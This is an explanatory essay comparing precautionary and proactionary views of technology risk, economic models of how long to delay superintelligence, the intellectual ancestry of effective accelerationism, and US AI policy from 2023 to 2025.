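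By the start of 2026, the institutes' published positions differed more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank close to progress studies, had opposed selling advanced AI chips to China. In *The Launch Sequence* (2025), it proposed government-funded projects that closely resemble d/acc, such as using AI to rewrite old, insecure software and monitoring the environment for new pathogens. Buterin is wary of export controls because they rely on trusting "our side", and would rather restrict everyone equally. The Abundance Institute, a free-market group in Utah with no connection to Klein and Thompson's book, had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

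Not all abundance politicians want light rules for AI either. Scott Wiener, a California state senator known for laws that make cities approve housing faster, wrote SB-1047. After the governor vetoed it, Wiener wrote the milder 2025 safety-plan law that Anthropic supported. Also in 2025, Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI safety, started a $120 million fund for abundance and growth. Both wanted homes and laboratories to be easier to build and AI companies to be watched more closely.

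## Who must prove that a technology is safe?

Scott Wiener's bills on housing and AI put the burden of proof on different parties. A California city that wants to refuse certain new homes has to justify the refusal, whereas SB-1047 would have made the developer of a very large AI model test it for dangers. This difference matters mainly when the evidence about a technology's safety is unclear, because whoever has the burden of proof then usually loses.

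### Two versions of precaution

Governments agreed on a mild version of the precautionary principle at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The text does not mention the burden of proof. It lowers the standard of proof, but a government still has to identify a serious threat and find a cost-effective measure.

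Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others went much further in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe, rather than requiring the public to prove that it is dangerous. The participants complained that ordinary risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. That complaint was reasonable for asbestos, for example, which governments were slow to restrict.

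### More's reply

Max More wrote his alternative, *The Proactionary Principle*, after the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004. It argued that precaution assumes the worst about new technology while ignoring natural dangers and the harm that restrictions do. More thought that if earlier generations had applied precaution widely, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He quoted the Wingspread statement without the word "fully", which makes the statement look somewhat more extreme than it is.

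The first draft had seven rules. The second version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) had ten, although its introduction promised nine:

1. People should be free to innovate, and anyone who proposes a restriction has the burden of proof.
2. Decision-makers should rely on science and explicit forecasts, not on emotion.
3. They should consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities that a restriction would lose.
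4. They should listen to everyone the decision may affect.
5. They should use the simplest methods that will do the job.
6. Known threats come before hypothetical ones.
7. Technological and natural risks deserve equal treatment.
8. A restriction needs a harm that is both severe and reasonably probable, and must be in proportion to it.
9. Human life comes before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, and more certain or irreversible harms before less certain or temporary ones.
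10. Decision-makers should set a time to reconsider.

Much of this is uncontroversial. The Wingspread participants also wanted an open process that examined all the alternatives, including no action. The disagreement is over the first rule, which fits awkwardly with the seventh. Someone who gave equal weight to the risks of acting and of not acting would need a presumption in favour of either only to break a tie. More's case for the presumption is that people learn by trying things, so a society that forbids experiments loses knowledge as well as products.

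### Why strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought the Wingspread kind of precaution failed for a different reason. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because action and inaction both create risks. Suppose a company has a promising heart drug. If the regulator approves it now, side effects may kill some patients. Refusing it may let others die whom the drug would have saved, and a long trial leaves those patients at risk until it ends. A rule against every possible harm forbids all three choices.

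According to Sunstein, people think the precautionary principle gives an answer only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, tend to think nature is kind, and recall vivid dangers more easily than common ones. Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous research is open to the same criticism if it leaves out the medicines the research might have produced.

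A defender of the Wingspread statement could answer that only the "proponent of an activity" has to prove anything, and a regulator who blocks an activity is not proposing one. This makes the rule usable, but only by assuming that the present situation needs no justification, which is the assumption Sunstein attacks. The Rio version mostly avoids his objection, because a government that has to choose cost-effective measures can compare the harm from regulating with the harm from not regulating. Sunstein accepted that even a low risk of disaster may justify spending money to prevent it.

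### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

More's preferred remedy for harm is "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how well the airline industry has learned from accidents. After several de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in the 1950s, the company strengthened the cabin. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty in the last fifty years. A crash is sudden and obvious, and it costs the airline a lot of money. Asbestos and cigarettes took decades to kill people, and air pollution mostly harms people who never bought the product, so the market supplied much less safety in those cases.

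Nielsen's most worrying example is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In 1946, physicists had correctly concluded that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth. Engineers could correct their theory of lithium after Castle Bravo, but if the 1946 conclusion had been wrong, nobody would have been left to correct it.

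More could point out that his rules allow restrictions on probable and severe harms, and give priority to irreversible ones. But they also put known threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones. Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible, but it is hypothetical and, in 2005, seemed distant. The rules therefore give reasons both to prioritize it and to put other threats first, and if More listed his priorities in order of importance, irreversibility is the least important of them.

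But anyone can imagine a way for almost any invention to end the world, so a rule that blocked every invention that could conceivably do so would be as useless as the strong precaution that Sunstein criticised. There has to be some reason to think the disaster is realistic, and people who agree on that principle still disagree about AI.

### A duty to take risks

More wanted governments to let people take risks. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, a lawyer, went further and thought that governments should encourage people to take them. The Breakthrough Institute's essay *The Proactionary Principle*, which has a similar outlook, traces precaution to an early nineteenth-century German rule that foresters should leave each generation as much wood as the last had. It criticizes this view of the world as too static, and reports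 that some critics want government to put promoting humanity ahead of protecting it.

The duty follows from that change of purpose, because if a government exists to raise humanity above its present condition, and this requires dangerous experiments, anyone who refuses to take part is holding everyone else back. A government that exists mainly to protect people can let each of them decide which dangers are worth facing. Fuller and Lipinska also had a religious reason, since they imagined, as Thomas puts it, "serving God by becoming God". They wanted people to treat their genes as capital to invest, and a welfare state that would make risk-taking more secure.

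More's principle protects people's freedom to experiment, and that freedom would mean little without a right to refuse. A duty to take risks weakens that right, probably most for people too poor or ill to resist pressure. Welfare payments can help someone injured in an experiment, but not someone killed in one, and other people get most of the benefit from what the experimenters learn.

Discussing fossil fuels, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that people's views on how much knowledge is enough to act tend to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. The companies gain from acting early and don't suffer all the harm from contamination, while people who may have to drink the water have more reason to wait. A volunteer in a drug trial chooses the danger, but nobody could opt out of a dangerous superintelligence, so its developers would be taking the risk on everyone's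 behalf.

### How much safety a year's delay must buy

Suppose again, in Andreessen's favour, that AI would prevent every death. A year's delay then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

60 million deaths a year / 8.2 billion people = 0.73 percentage points.

In this calculation, the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone should still oppose a delay that wouldn't lower that chance, while someone who puts it at 2% should support a delay that would halve it.

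The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would make life twice as good but no longer, and the average person has 40 years left | 1.25 percentage points |
| AI would prevent all 60 million deaths | 0.73 |
| AI would prevent them all, but each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.18 |
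| AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths | 0.073 |
| AI would prevent all the deaths, and 82 billion future people count as much as those alive | 0.067 |

The last row covers only about six centuries of births at the present rate. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a much longer future in which humanity's descendants settle other galaxies. Galaxies last for billions of years, so one per cent of that future amounts to at least ten million years. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in a billion.

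Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist as much as people who do, which many people reject. The conclusion also gives less practical guidance than it seems to, because nobody can tell whether a given policy lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion or raises it by as much. Waiting also carries existential risks, such as engineered plagues, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these continuing risks against the single large risk of launching a superintelligence, and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. So a person who cares only about humanity's long-term survival need not want to wait for ever.

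### Jones and the value of getting richer

The economist Charles Jones, in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), asked how much risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger. It should stop when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = 10% / 1% = 10.

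At that point, 10% more consumption is worth as much as avoiding a 1% chance of death. Jones starts with a ratio of about 6, so at first it makes sense to use AI. As people grow richer, they value another purchase less and staying alive more, so the ratio rises.

How fast it rises depends on people's attitude to risk, which Jones represents with a number, γ. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. By Jones's calculation, if γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make consumption about 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, society should use AI for only four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%, and if γ is 3, for less than two and a half years. People who expect the same effects from AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to stop using it.

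But Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also makes them live longer. Extra goods are worth less to people the more they already have, but extra years of life can be as valuable as the years that AI puts at risk.

### Bostrom returns to the question

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with longer lives and counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, then launching it at once gives them a longer life on average as long as

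(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This looks like a complete reversal of his view in 2003, but it mostly reflects whose interests he counts. He left the interests of possible future generations for later work.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it does not answer someone who wants to wait ten years. Bostrom's next model does. If people die at a yearly rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after it, and a starting risk *p₀* falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

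*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

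The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year among today's population. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people who will die within 40 years will not die soon. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months with Bostrom's death rate, but more than eight years with a rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing of the population during the wait.

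Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it directly instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

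In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That fairly describes the paper's advice for the period before advanced AI systems exist, though Verdon and Andreessen don't share Bostrom's interest in a pause at the end. Bostrom adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

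### What would settle the question

Agreement about the size of the risk would help most. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) explains that regulators don't always need exact probabilities. If a technology would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, they should not ban it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails if the possible harm ranges from nothing to extinction, the possible benefit is also enormous, and nobody can say how likely any outcome is, as some people think is true of AI.

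An article in Lawfare recommends that regulators in that situation choose the AI policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein is more doubtful, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought this rule made most sense when people cared little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about those gains. The rule is easier to defend for a safety test that delays a model by a month than for a ban that might deprive a generation of new medicines.

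People would also need evidence that delay reduces the danger. The break-even figure assumes that researchers use the extra year well, but Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries, or chips might keep improving so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might also make people less willing to accept a later one. Supporters of a pause could answer some of these objections by showing that safety researchers are solving problems faster than developers are creating them. Supporters of d/acc would also use the time to build defences, and progress on these might be easier to measure.

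Even good evidence is useless if it comes too late. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. Such tests usually expose a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they would be far too crude to detect a 0.73-percentage-point fall in risk. Nielsen expects that many of the dangers, unlike a plane crash, will stay hidden inside the models for a long time. The people in charge must also be willing to act on a bad result, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

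## Do today's accelerationists descend from the Extropians?

Max More put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict a technology, and Andreessen and Verdon do the same. All three also use Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Andreessen and Verdon may have learned these ideas from the Extropians or from Nick Land, or reached them independently while arguing with similar opponents. More than one explanation may be right, since a movement can take its vocabulary from one place and its economics from another.

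The best evidence of descent is a founder naming a source. Personal contact or a shared organisation is also good evidence, if ideas passed through it. Shared reading is weaker evidence, because two people can read the same book without having heard of each other. Shared arguments are the weakest, because people who face the same objections often come up with the same answers.

### What the founders acknowledge

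Land has the best-documented influence. Jezos and bayeslord credited him in 2022 with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that a note to their text cites his "original founding text for accelerationism". The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* mentions that Andreessen counts Land among his "patron saints". In a December 2023 interview with Fridman, Verdon spoke of "techno-capital", "hyperstitious" ideas and "deterritorialization". These words come from Land's circle or from the French philosophers it read, though Verdon never mentioned Land.

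Verdon borrowed more of Land's vocabulary than of his pessimism about people. He told Fridman that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and that listeners were "far more in control of the future than you think", whereas Land thought people had less control than they believed.

The founders mentioned transhumanism in 2022 only to distance themselves from it, writing that, unlike transhumanists, they had no particular allegiance to biology. That description of transhumanists fits the Extropians poorly. In the 1995 version of his principles, More looked forward to the "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments". The founders either had not read More or did not have him in mind, and neither suggests that they were his close followers.

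In November 2024, More announced an essay on e/acc in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he finds that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in the work of several writers on the Singularity. He thinks e/acc misdescribes transhumanism, and he criticises its call to follow the will of the universe, but he concludes that it is "more right than wrong". He also suggests a "long/acc" that would put longer lives first. More can recognise his own ideas better than most people, but he has an obvious interest in getting credit for them, and by calling the roots "unacknowledged" he concedes that e/acc's founders have not given him any.

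The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, looks like a tribute to the Extropians, and he probably owes the word to them at least indirectly. But he does not seem to have explained the name in public, and he described the company's origins to Fridman at length without mentioning them. A physicist who builds hardware around thermodynamics also has a good reason to want a word for the opposite of entropy. By 2023, people were using "extropian" as an adjective without thinking of a particular movement. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, for example, praised Andreessen's manifesto for its "extropian enthusiasm".

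Verdon's story supports the view that he invented e/acc independently of the Extropians. He told Fridman that he had noticed a lot of pessimism about technology in late 2021 and early 2022 and wanted to spread optimism. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, similarly describes e/acc as a "counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". The tweet that launched e/acc, quoted in The New Atlantis, called it a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Founders tend to remember themselves as original, so this testimony deserves some skepticism. The "doomers" also came partly from the Extropians' email list, where Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued about the Singularity in the 1990s. So even if Verdon hadn't read any Extropians, he was responding to some of their former members.

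### People and institutions

The Extropy Institute closed sixteen years before e/acc began, and Verdon says that e/acc has no formal organisation. The Extropians and e/acc therefore share no institution, and the remaining links between them are individual people.

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* quotes a list of the mailing list's notable members. Besides Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they include Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money. None of them founded e/acc, and Verdon was a child in the mailing list's best years. Judged by people alone, the AI safety camp has a much better claim to descend from the Extropians than the accelerationists do.

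The link through Finney, Dai and Szabo is less direct. Bitcoin's design drew on Dai's work, and Finney received the first bitcoin payment. Andreessen's firm later invested heavily in cryptocurrency. Andreessen also backed Pronomos Capital, a fund run by Patri Friedman for new self-governing cities. Tom Bell had advised Friedman's seasteading movement. Some Extropian projects thus found rich supporters in Silicon Valley, but a person can invest in a cryptocurrency without adopting its inventors' philosophy.

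Some old Extropians have come to e/acc. A self-described "card-carrying extropian" writes in Turing Church that e/acc gives him "similar vibes" and covers the subjects Extropians used to discuss on their email list. This is good evidence that the movements appeal to the same kind of person, but it does not show where Verdon got his ideas.

### Two reading lists

More attached a reading list to his 1998 principles. It contains 65 authors and editors, not counting an organisation, and the table counts each of them once. Andreessen ended his 2023 manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommended in place of footnotes.

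| Part of More's list | People | Also among Andreessen's patron saints |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and society | 7 | David Friedman, Friedrich Hayek, Kevin Kelly, Julian Simon |
| Psychology | 6 | Matt Ridley |
| Science, technology, philosophy, longevity, history, the future, art and fiction | 52 | None |

Five people appear on both lists, about 8% of More's and 9% of Andreessen's. Ayn Rand is not counted among them because, although More recommended her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, Andreessen listed its hero, John Galt, instead of Rand herself.

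The overlap is mostly in economics. Four of More's seven authors on that subject are also among Andreessen's patron saints. The other three are Ronald Coase, Karl Popper and Herman Kahn, who edited a book with Simon. But Andreessen left out everyone who made the Extropians unusual: Drexler on nanotechnology, Hans Moravec on robots, Robert Ettinger on freezing the dead, Vernor Vinge, and FM-2030, whose *Up-Wingers* More had by then added to the list. Kurzweil is the patron saint closest to transhumanism, but he was not on More's list, and he wrote best-sellers, so Andreessen could have found him without the Extropians.

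Andreessen could easily have found the shared economists elsewhere too. He also lists Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman, Thomas Sowell and Frédéric Bastiat, all standard libertarian reading and all absent from More's list. The Extropians drew on the same tradition, and in 1995 The Observer named Rand and Hayek among their sources. Wired may be another common background. The magazine introduced many readers to the Extropians in 1994, and Andreessen's patron saints include both Kelly, its founding executive editor, and Louis Rossetto, its co-founder.

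The count may understate what the two men have in common, because many of Andreessen's saints wrote their best-known books after 1998. It may also overstate it, because listing someone does not mean agreeing with them, as More warned his readers. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, points out that Hayek fiercely criticised what he called the "religion of the engineers", the faith in technical experts that Farrell thinks Andreessen's manifesto resembles. The comparison also concerns Andreessen, who did not found e/acc, though he listed both of its founders as saints.

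### Similar arguments with different endings

Some passages of More's principles could be mistaken for e/acc writing. In 1998 he wanted to "sustain and quicken" evolution, and he regarded humans as a transitional stage. His reading list included *Order Out of Chaos*, by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers, which is about how order can arise in systems far from equilibrium. Verdon works on this branch of physics, but he had studied it professionally and credits Jeremy England, so he did not need More's list to learn about it.

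The Extropian Max More rejected passive faith in any "external force", whether God, the state or aliens, because he thought it made people wait for others to solve their problems. He also wrote that Extropians did not pursue technological advance for its own sake. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, want people to follow the will of the universe. This comes close to the faith More rejected, although they don't recommend waiting for others to act.

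They disagree even more about death. Verdon told Fridman "I am for death", arguing that an immortal king or company would stop the system from adapting.

Ecstatic Integration calls Land's accelerationism "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism". If that is right, e/acc would descend from the Extropians through Land. The two movements are similar in that both expected technology to carry intelligence beyond the human. But Land started from French philosophy and More from Hayek, and showing influence would require evidence that Land was reading the Extropians in the early 1990s.

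### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on ethical AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a much larger family in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern philosophy of spreading intelligence through space, and longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres also places e/acc in the family. The Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by Torres, describes an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide. Accelerationism and effective altruism are an inch apart on it, and both are three feet from the study of AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms.

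Gebru and Torres make a historical claim, that these ideologies grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and a moral one, that they lead people to neglect present harms for the sake of a utopia. They also make an engineering argument, which deserves an answer whether or not the historical claim is true. They argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so engineers cannot specify and test it as they would a bridge, and should build systems for particular tasks instead.

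Huxley is nonetheless among their best evidence, because the man who popularised "transhumanism" was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility of less intelligent people having more children, although he expected genetic engineering to arrive before this mattered. He also sent a racist message to the Extropians' list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. The same people also appear in several of the seven movements, and Bostrom belongs in at least three.

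James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the thesis in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They thought it presented a loose set of acquaintances as a conspiracy and left out the socialists who had wanted to transform humanity. The omission matters, but including those socialists helps the movement's reputation less than Hughes and Sennesh might like, since two of them, Haldane and Bernal, also favoured eugenics. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) objected that Gebru and Torres treat people who disagree deeply as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context.

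The charge of guilt by association is partly fair. In the early twentieth century eugenics attracted conservatives, liberals and socialists, and John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society, which doesn't make his economics wrong. The history counts against present-day transhumanists only where they still hold the old beliefs, such as that some groups are innately inferior. Gebru and Torres argue that such beliefs persist, but they need to show this person by person, and wanting to live longer or avoid extinction is not evidence of it. FM-2030's plan to select the world's newborns looks much more like the old eugenics than More's principle that individuals should make their own choices does.

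The thesis is better for tracing who met whom than for predicting what they want. Neşe Devenot's *TESCREAL hallucinations* (2023) extends it from AI to psychedelic medicine and argues that hype about both fields serves to increase inequality. Thomas traces a similar line from early transhumanism to today's billionaires but organises it around "up" and "down" politics. Citation Needed explains the likeness between effective altruism and e/acc without appealing to shared ancestry, describing both as a "thin philosophical veneer" on what the technology industry wanted anyway. Common interests may well explain why investors like a philosophy, but they are less able to explain why its adherents disagree so bitterly about regulation.

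### Shared ancestry and present positions

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote to the same email list, and both came to fear superintelligence. Yudkowsky now wants a treaty to stop the race to build it, while Bostrom has suggested moving quickly towards it and perhaps pausing before full use. No one could have predicted from their shared background which of them would want to delay building it.

Ancestry also does not show how much a person would let AI decide. Verdon told Fridman that AI systems would make good points about how to run civilisation and that people should "hear them out", but that a single central mind would run it badly even if it were an AI. In 1998 Max More warned against surrendering one's judgement to others, though he was thinking of religion, politics and morals rather than machines.

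A legislator who has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence needs to know about these disagreements, even if, as Torres could reply, these people hope for much the same future and disagree only about how to reach it.

### Where the answer might be

Anyone can now search the archive of the Extropians' email list, which holds about 256,000 messages. It includes drafts such as the *Extropian Principles reading list* that More posted for comment in 1997. A historian could look for early messages from people who later invested in or advised accelerationist projects, and check whether phrases in e/acc's texts appeared there first. If a phrase matched, the historian would still need to show how it got from the list to Verdon.

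If that route exists, evidence of it is more likely to be in e/acc's own records: the founders' private messages from before May 2022, recordings of their early conversations on Twitter, drafts of the July 2022 text, and whatever Verdon wrote when he was choosing a name for his company. If the founders were sharing More's essays then, direct descent would become the best explanation. If they discovered him only after old Extropians began to congratulate them, it would seem much more likely that they developed their ideas separately and borrowed from Land. The papers of Land's Warwick group could also show whether anyone there subscribed to *Extropy*.

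Most of the people involved are alive and willing to talk. Max More discussed his current work in a recent recorded conversation with Turing Church, and Guillaume Verdon gives long interviews. An interviewer could ask Verdon why he called the company Extropic and when he first read More.

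## Did accelerationist ideas change AI policy?

In October 2023 the US government began requiring developers to report on their largest AI models. By December 2025 it was preparing to sue states that regulated AI. Andreessen and Verdon had wanted a change in this direction, and they may have persuaded officials to make it. But companies may have secured it through donations and lobbying, or officials may have been so worried about China that they would have loosened the rules anyway.

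These explanations can all be partly true, since a lobbyist can argue from fear of China and a donor can sincerely believe in acceleration. But they predict different policies. An official who accepts the accelerationists' arguments would resist restrictions even when a model looks dangerous. If companies bought the policy, it would favor the companies that paid. An official who worries mainly about China would drop rules that slow American developers and add rules that keep American technology out of Chinese hands.

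### Biden's order and the California veto

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto. It required developers to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a very large amount of computing at the time, and to share their safety test results. The order also proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but neither rule allowed officials to stop a release.

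That December, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order and to stop people using AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. These objections were mostly about political bias. Andreessen shared them, but people could hold them without a theory of technological progress.

California's SB-1047 would have gone further than Biden's order. It would have required developers to test their largest models and have a way to shut them down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Andreessen's firm, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

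Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is close to the precautionary view that Andreessen listed among his enemies. The accelerationists got the veto they wanted, but they hadn't converted Newsom to their views. He also mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That suggests he was concerned for the state's industry, and a governor can have that concern without receiving donations.

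### Little Tech chooses Trump

In July 2024, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", using "Little Tech" to mean start-ups. They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, partly because large companies can afford to comply with rules that ruin small ones. They promised to support politicians of either party who agreed with them. Less than two weeks later they endorsed Trump, citing Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and AI and a proposed tax on investment gains that people had not yet cashed in. Both men gave money to a super PAC supporting Trump, though Horowitz later said he would also donate to support Kamala Harris.

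Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order seven months before the endorsement, so the promise was not simply a reward for it. The alliance had a clearer effect on who carried out the promise. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for him, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to become a senior adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, took charge of the federal personnel office. Andreessen said he spent about half his time at Trump's Florida home after the election, helping to prepare the new government.

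Appointments like these make it hard to separate persuasion from company influence. Krishnan had spent years investing in start-ups, so no one needed to lobby him about them.

### The first year

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office and signed a replacement on 23 January 2025. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and set a 180-day deadline for an action plan. Its emphasis on dominance fits the rivalry explanation. It also called for AI systems free of "engineered social agendas", which repeated the campaign's complaint about bias. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, so the resulting alarm in Washington came too late to explain the repeal.

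Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit that February is much closer to accelerationist writing. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that the future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Andreessen's well-known 2020 essay was called "It's Time to Build". Vance also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, as Andreessen had argued in 2023 and again in the Little Tech agenda.

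The personal links are just as close. Vance had worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm, and Andreessen had invested in the fund Vance started afterwards. A month after the Paris speech, Vance spoke at a conference held by Andreessen's firm and called himself a member of both the populist and the techno-optimist tribes. The Paris speech is probably the best evidence that accelerationist ideas reached the top of the government. But economists have long been suspicious of companies that welcome regulation, and people throughout Silicon Valley describe their work as "building". Vance could have picked up both ideas during his years as an investor.

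*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, had "Accelerate AI Innovation" as its first heading. Just Security reports that technology optimists praised its call for a "try-first" culture and that some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support. Safety advocates had reason to support its proposals for research into how AI models work and for government tests for national security risks, including the risk that models might help people develop weapons. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan, had criticised SB-1047 but took such risks seriously. However much accelerationists influenced the heading, the plan also gave the government some of the tools it would use to restrict models a year later.

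Chip exports are the best test of the rivalry explanation in 2025. An administration that cared most about staying ahead of China should have kept advanced chips from Chinese developers. Instead, it let Nvidia resume selling them a weakened chip in the summer, and in December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy a much stronger one if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for access to the market. Sacks argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that America would win by making the world depend on its technology. His argument is coherent, but it also served Nvidia's interests. The decision supports the company explanation more than the rivalry explanation.

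### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, the main American rules on AI came from the states. The industry's chief goal in Washington became preemption, the use of federal law to override state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. OpenAI and Andreessen's firm had both asked for federal rules to replace state ones.

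The idea of pausing new rules came from people who believed in it. In 2024, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who had defended what he called permissionless innovation for a decade, proposed a "learning period" for AI during which governments would hold off regulating. He started from a position much like Max More's proactionary principle. The proposal may therefore have originated in persuasion, but company lobbying better explains how it got into a budget bill.

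The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had defended their states' right to legislate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the moratorium would block laws protecting children and musicians. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the industry's money and its warnings about China had not won over enough Republicans to pass it.

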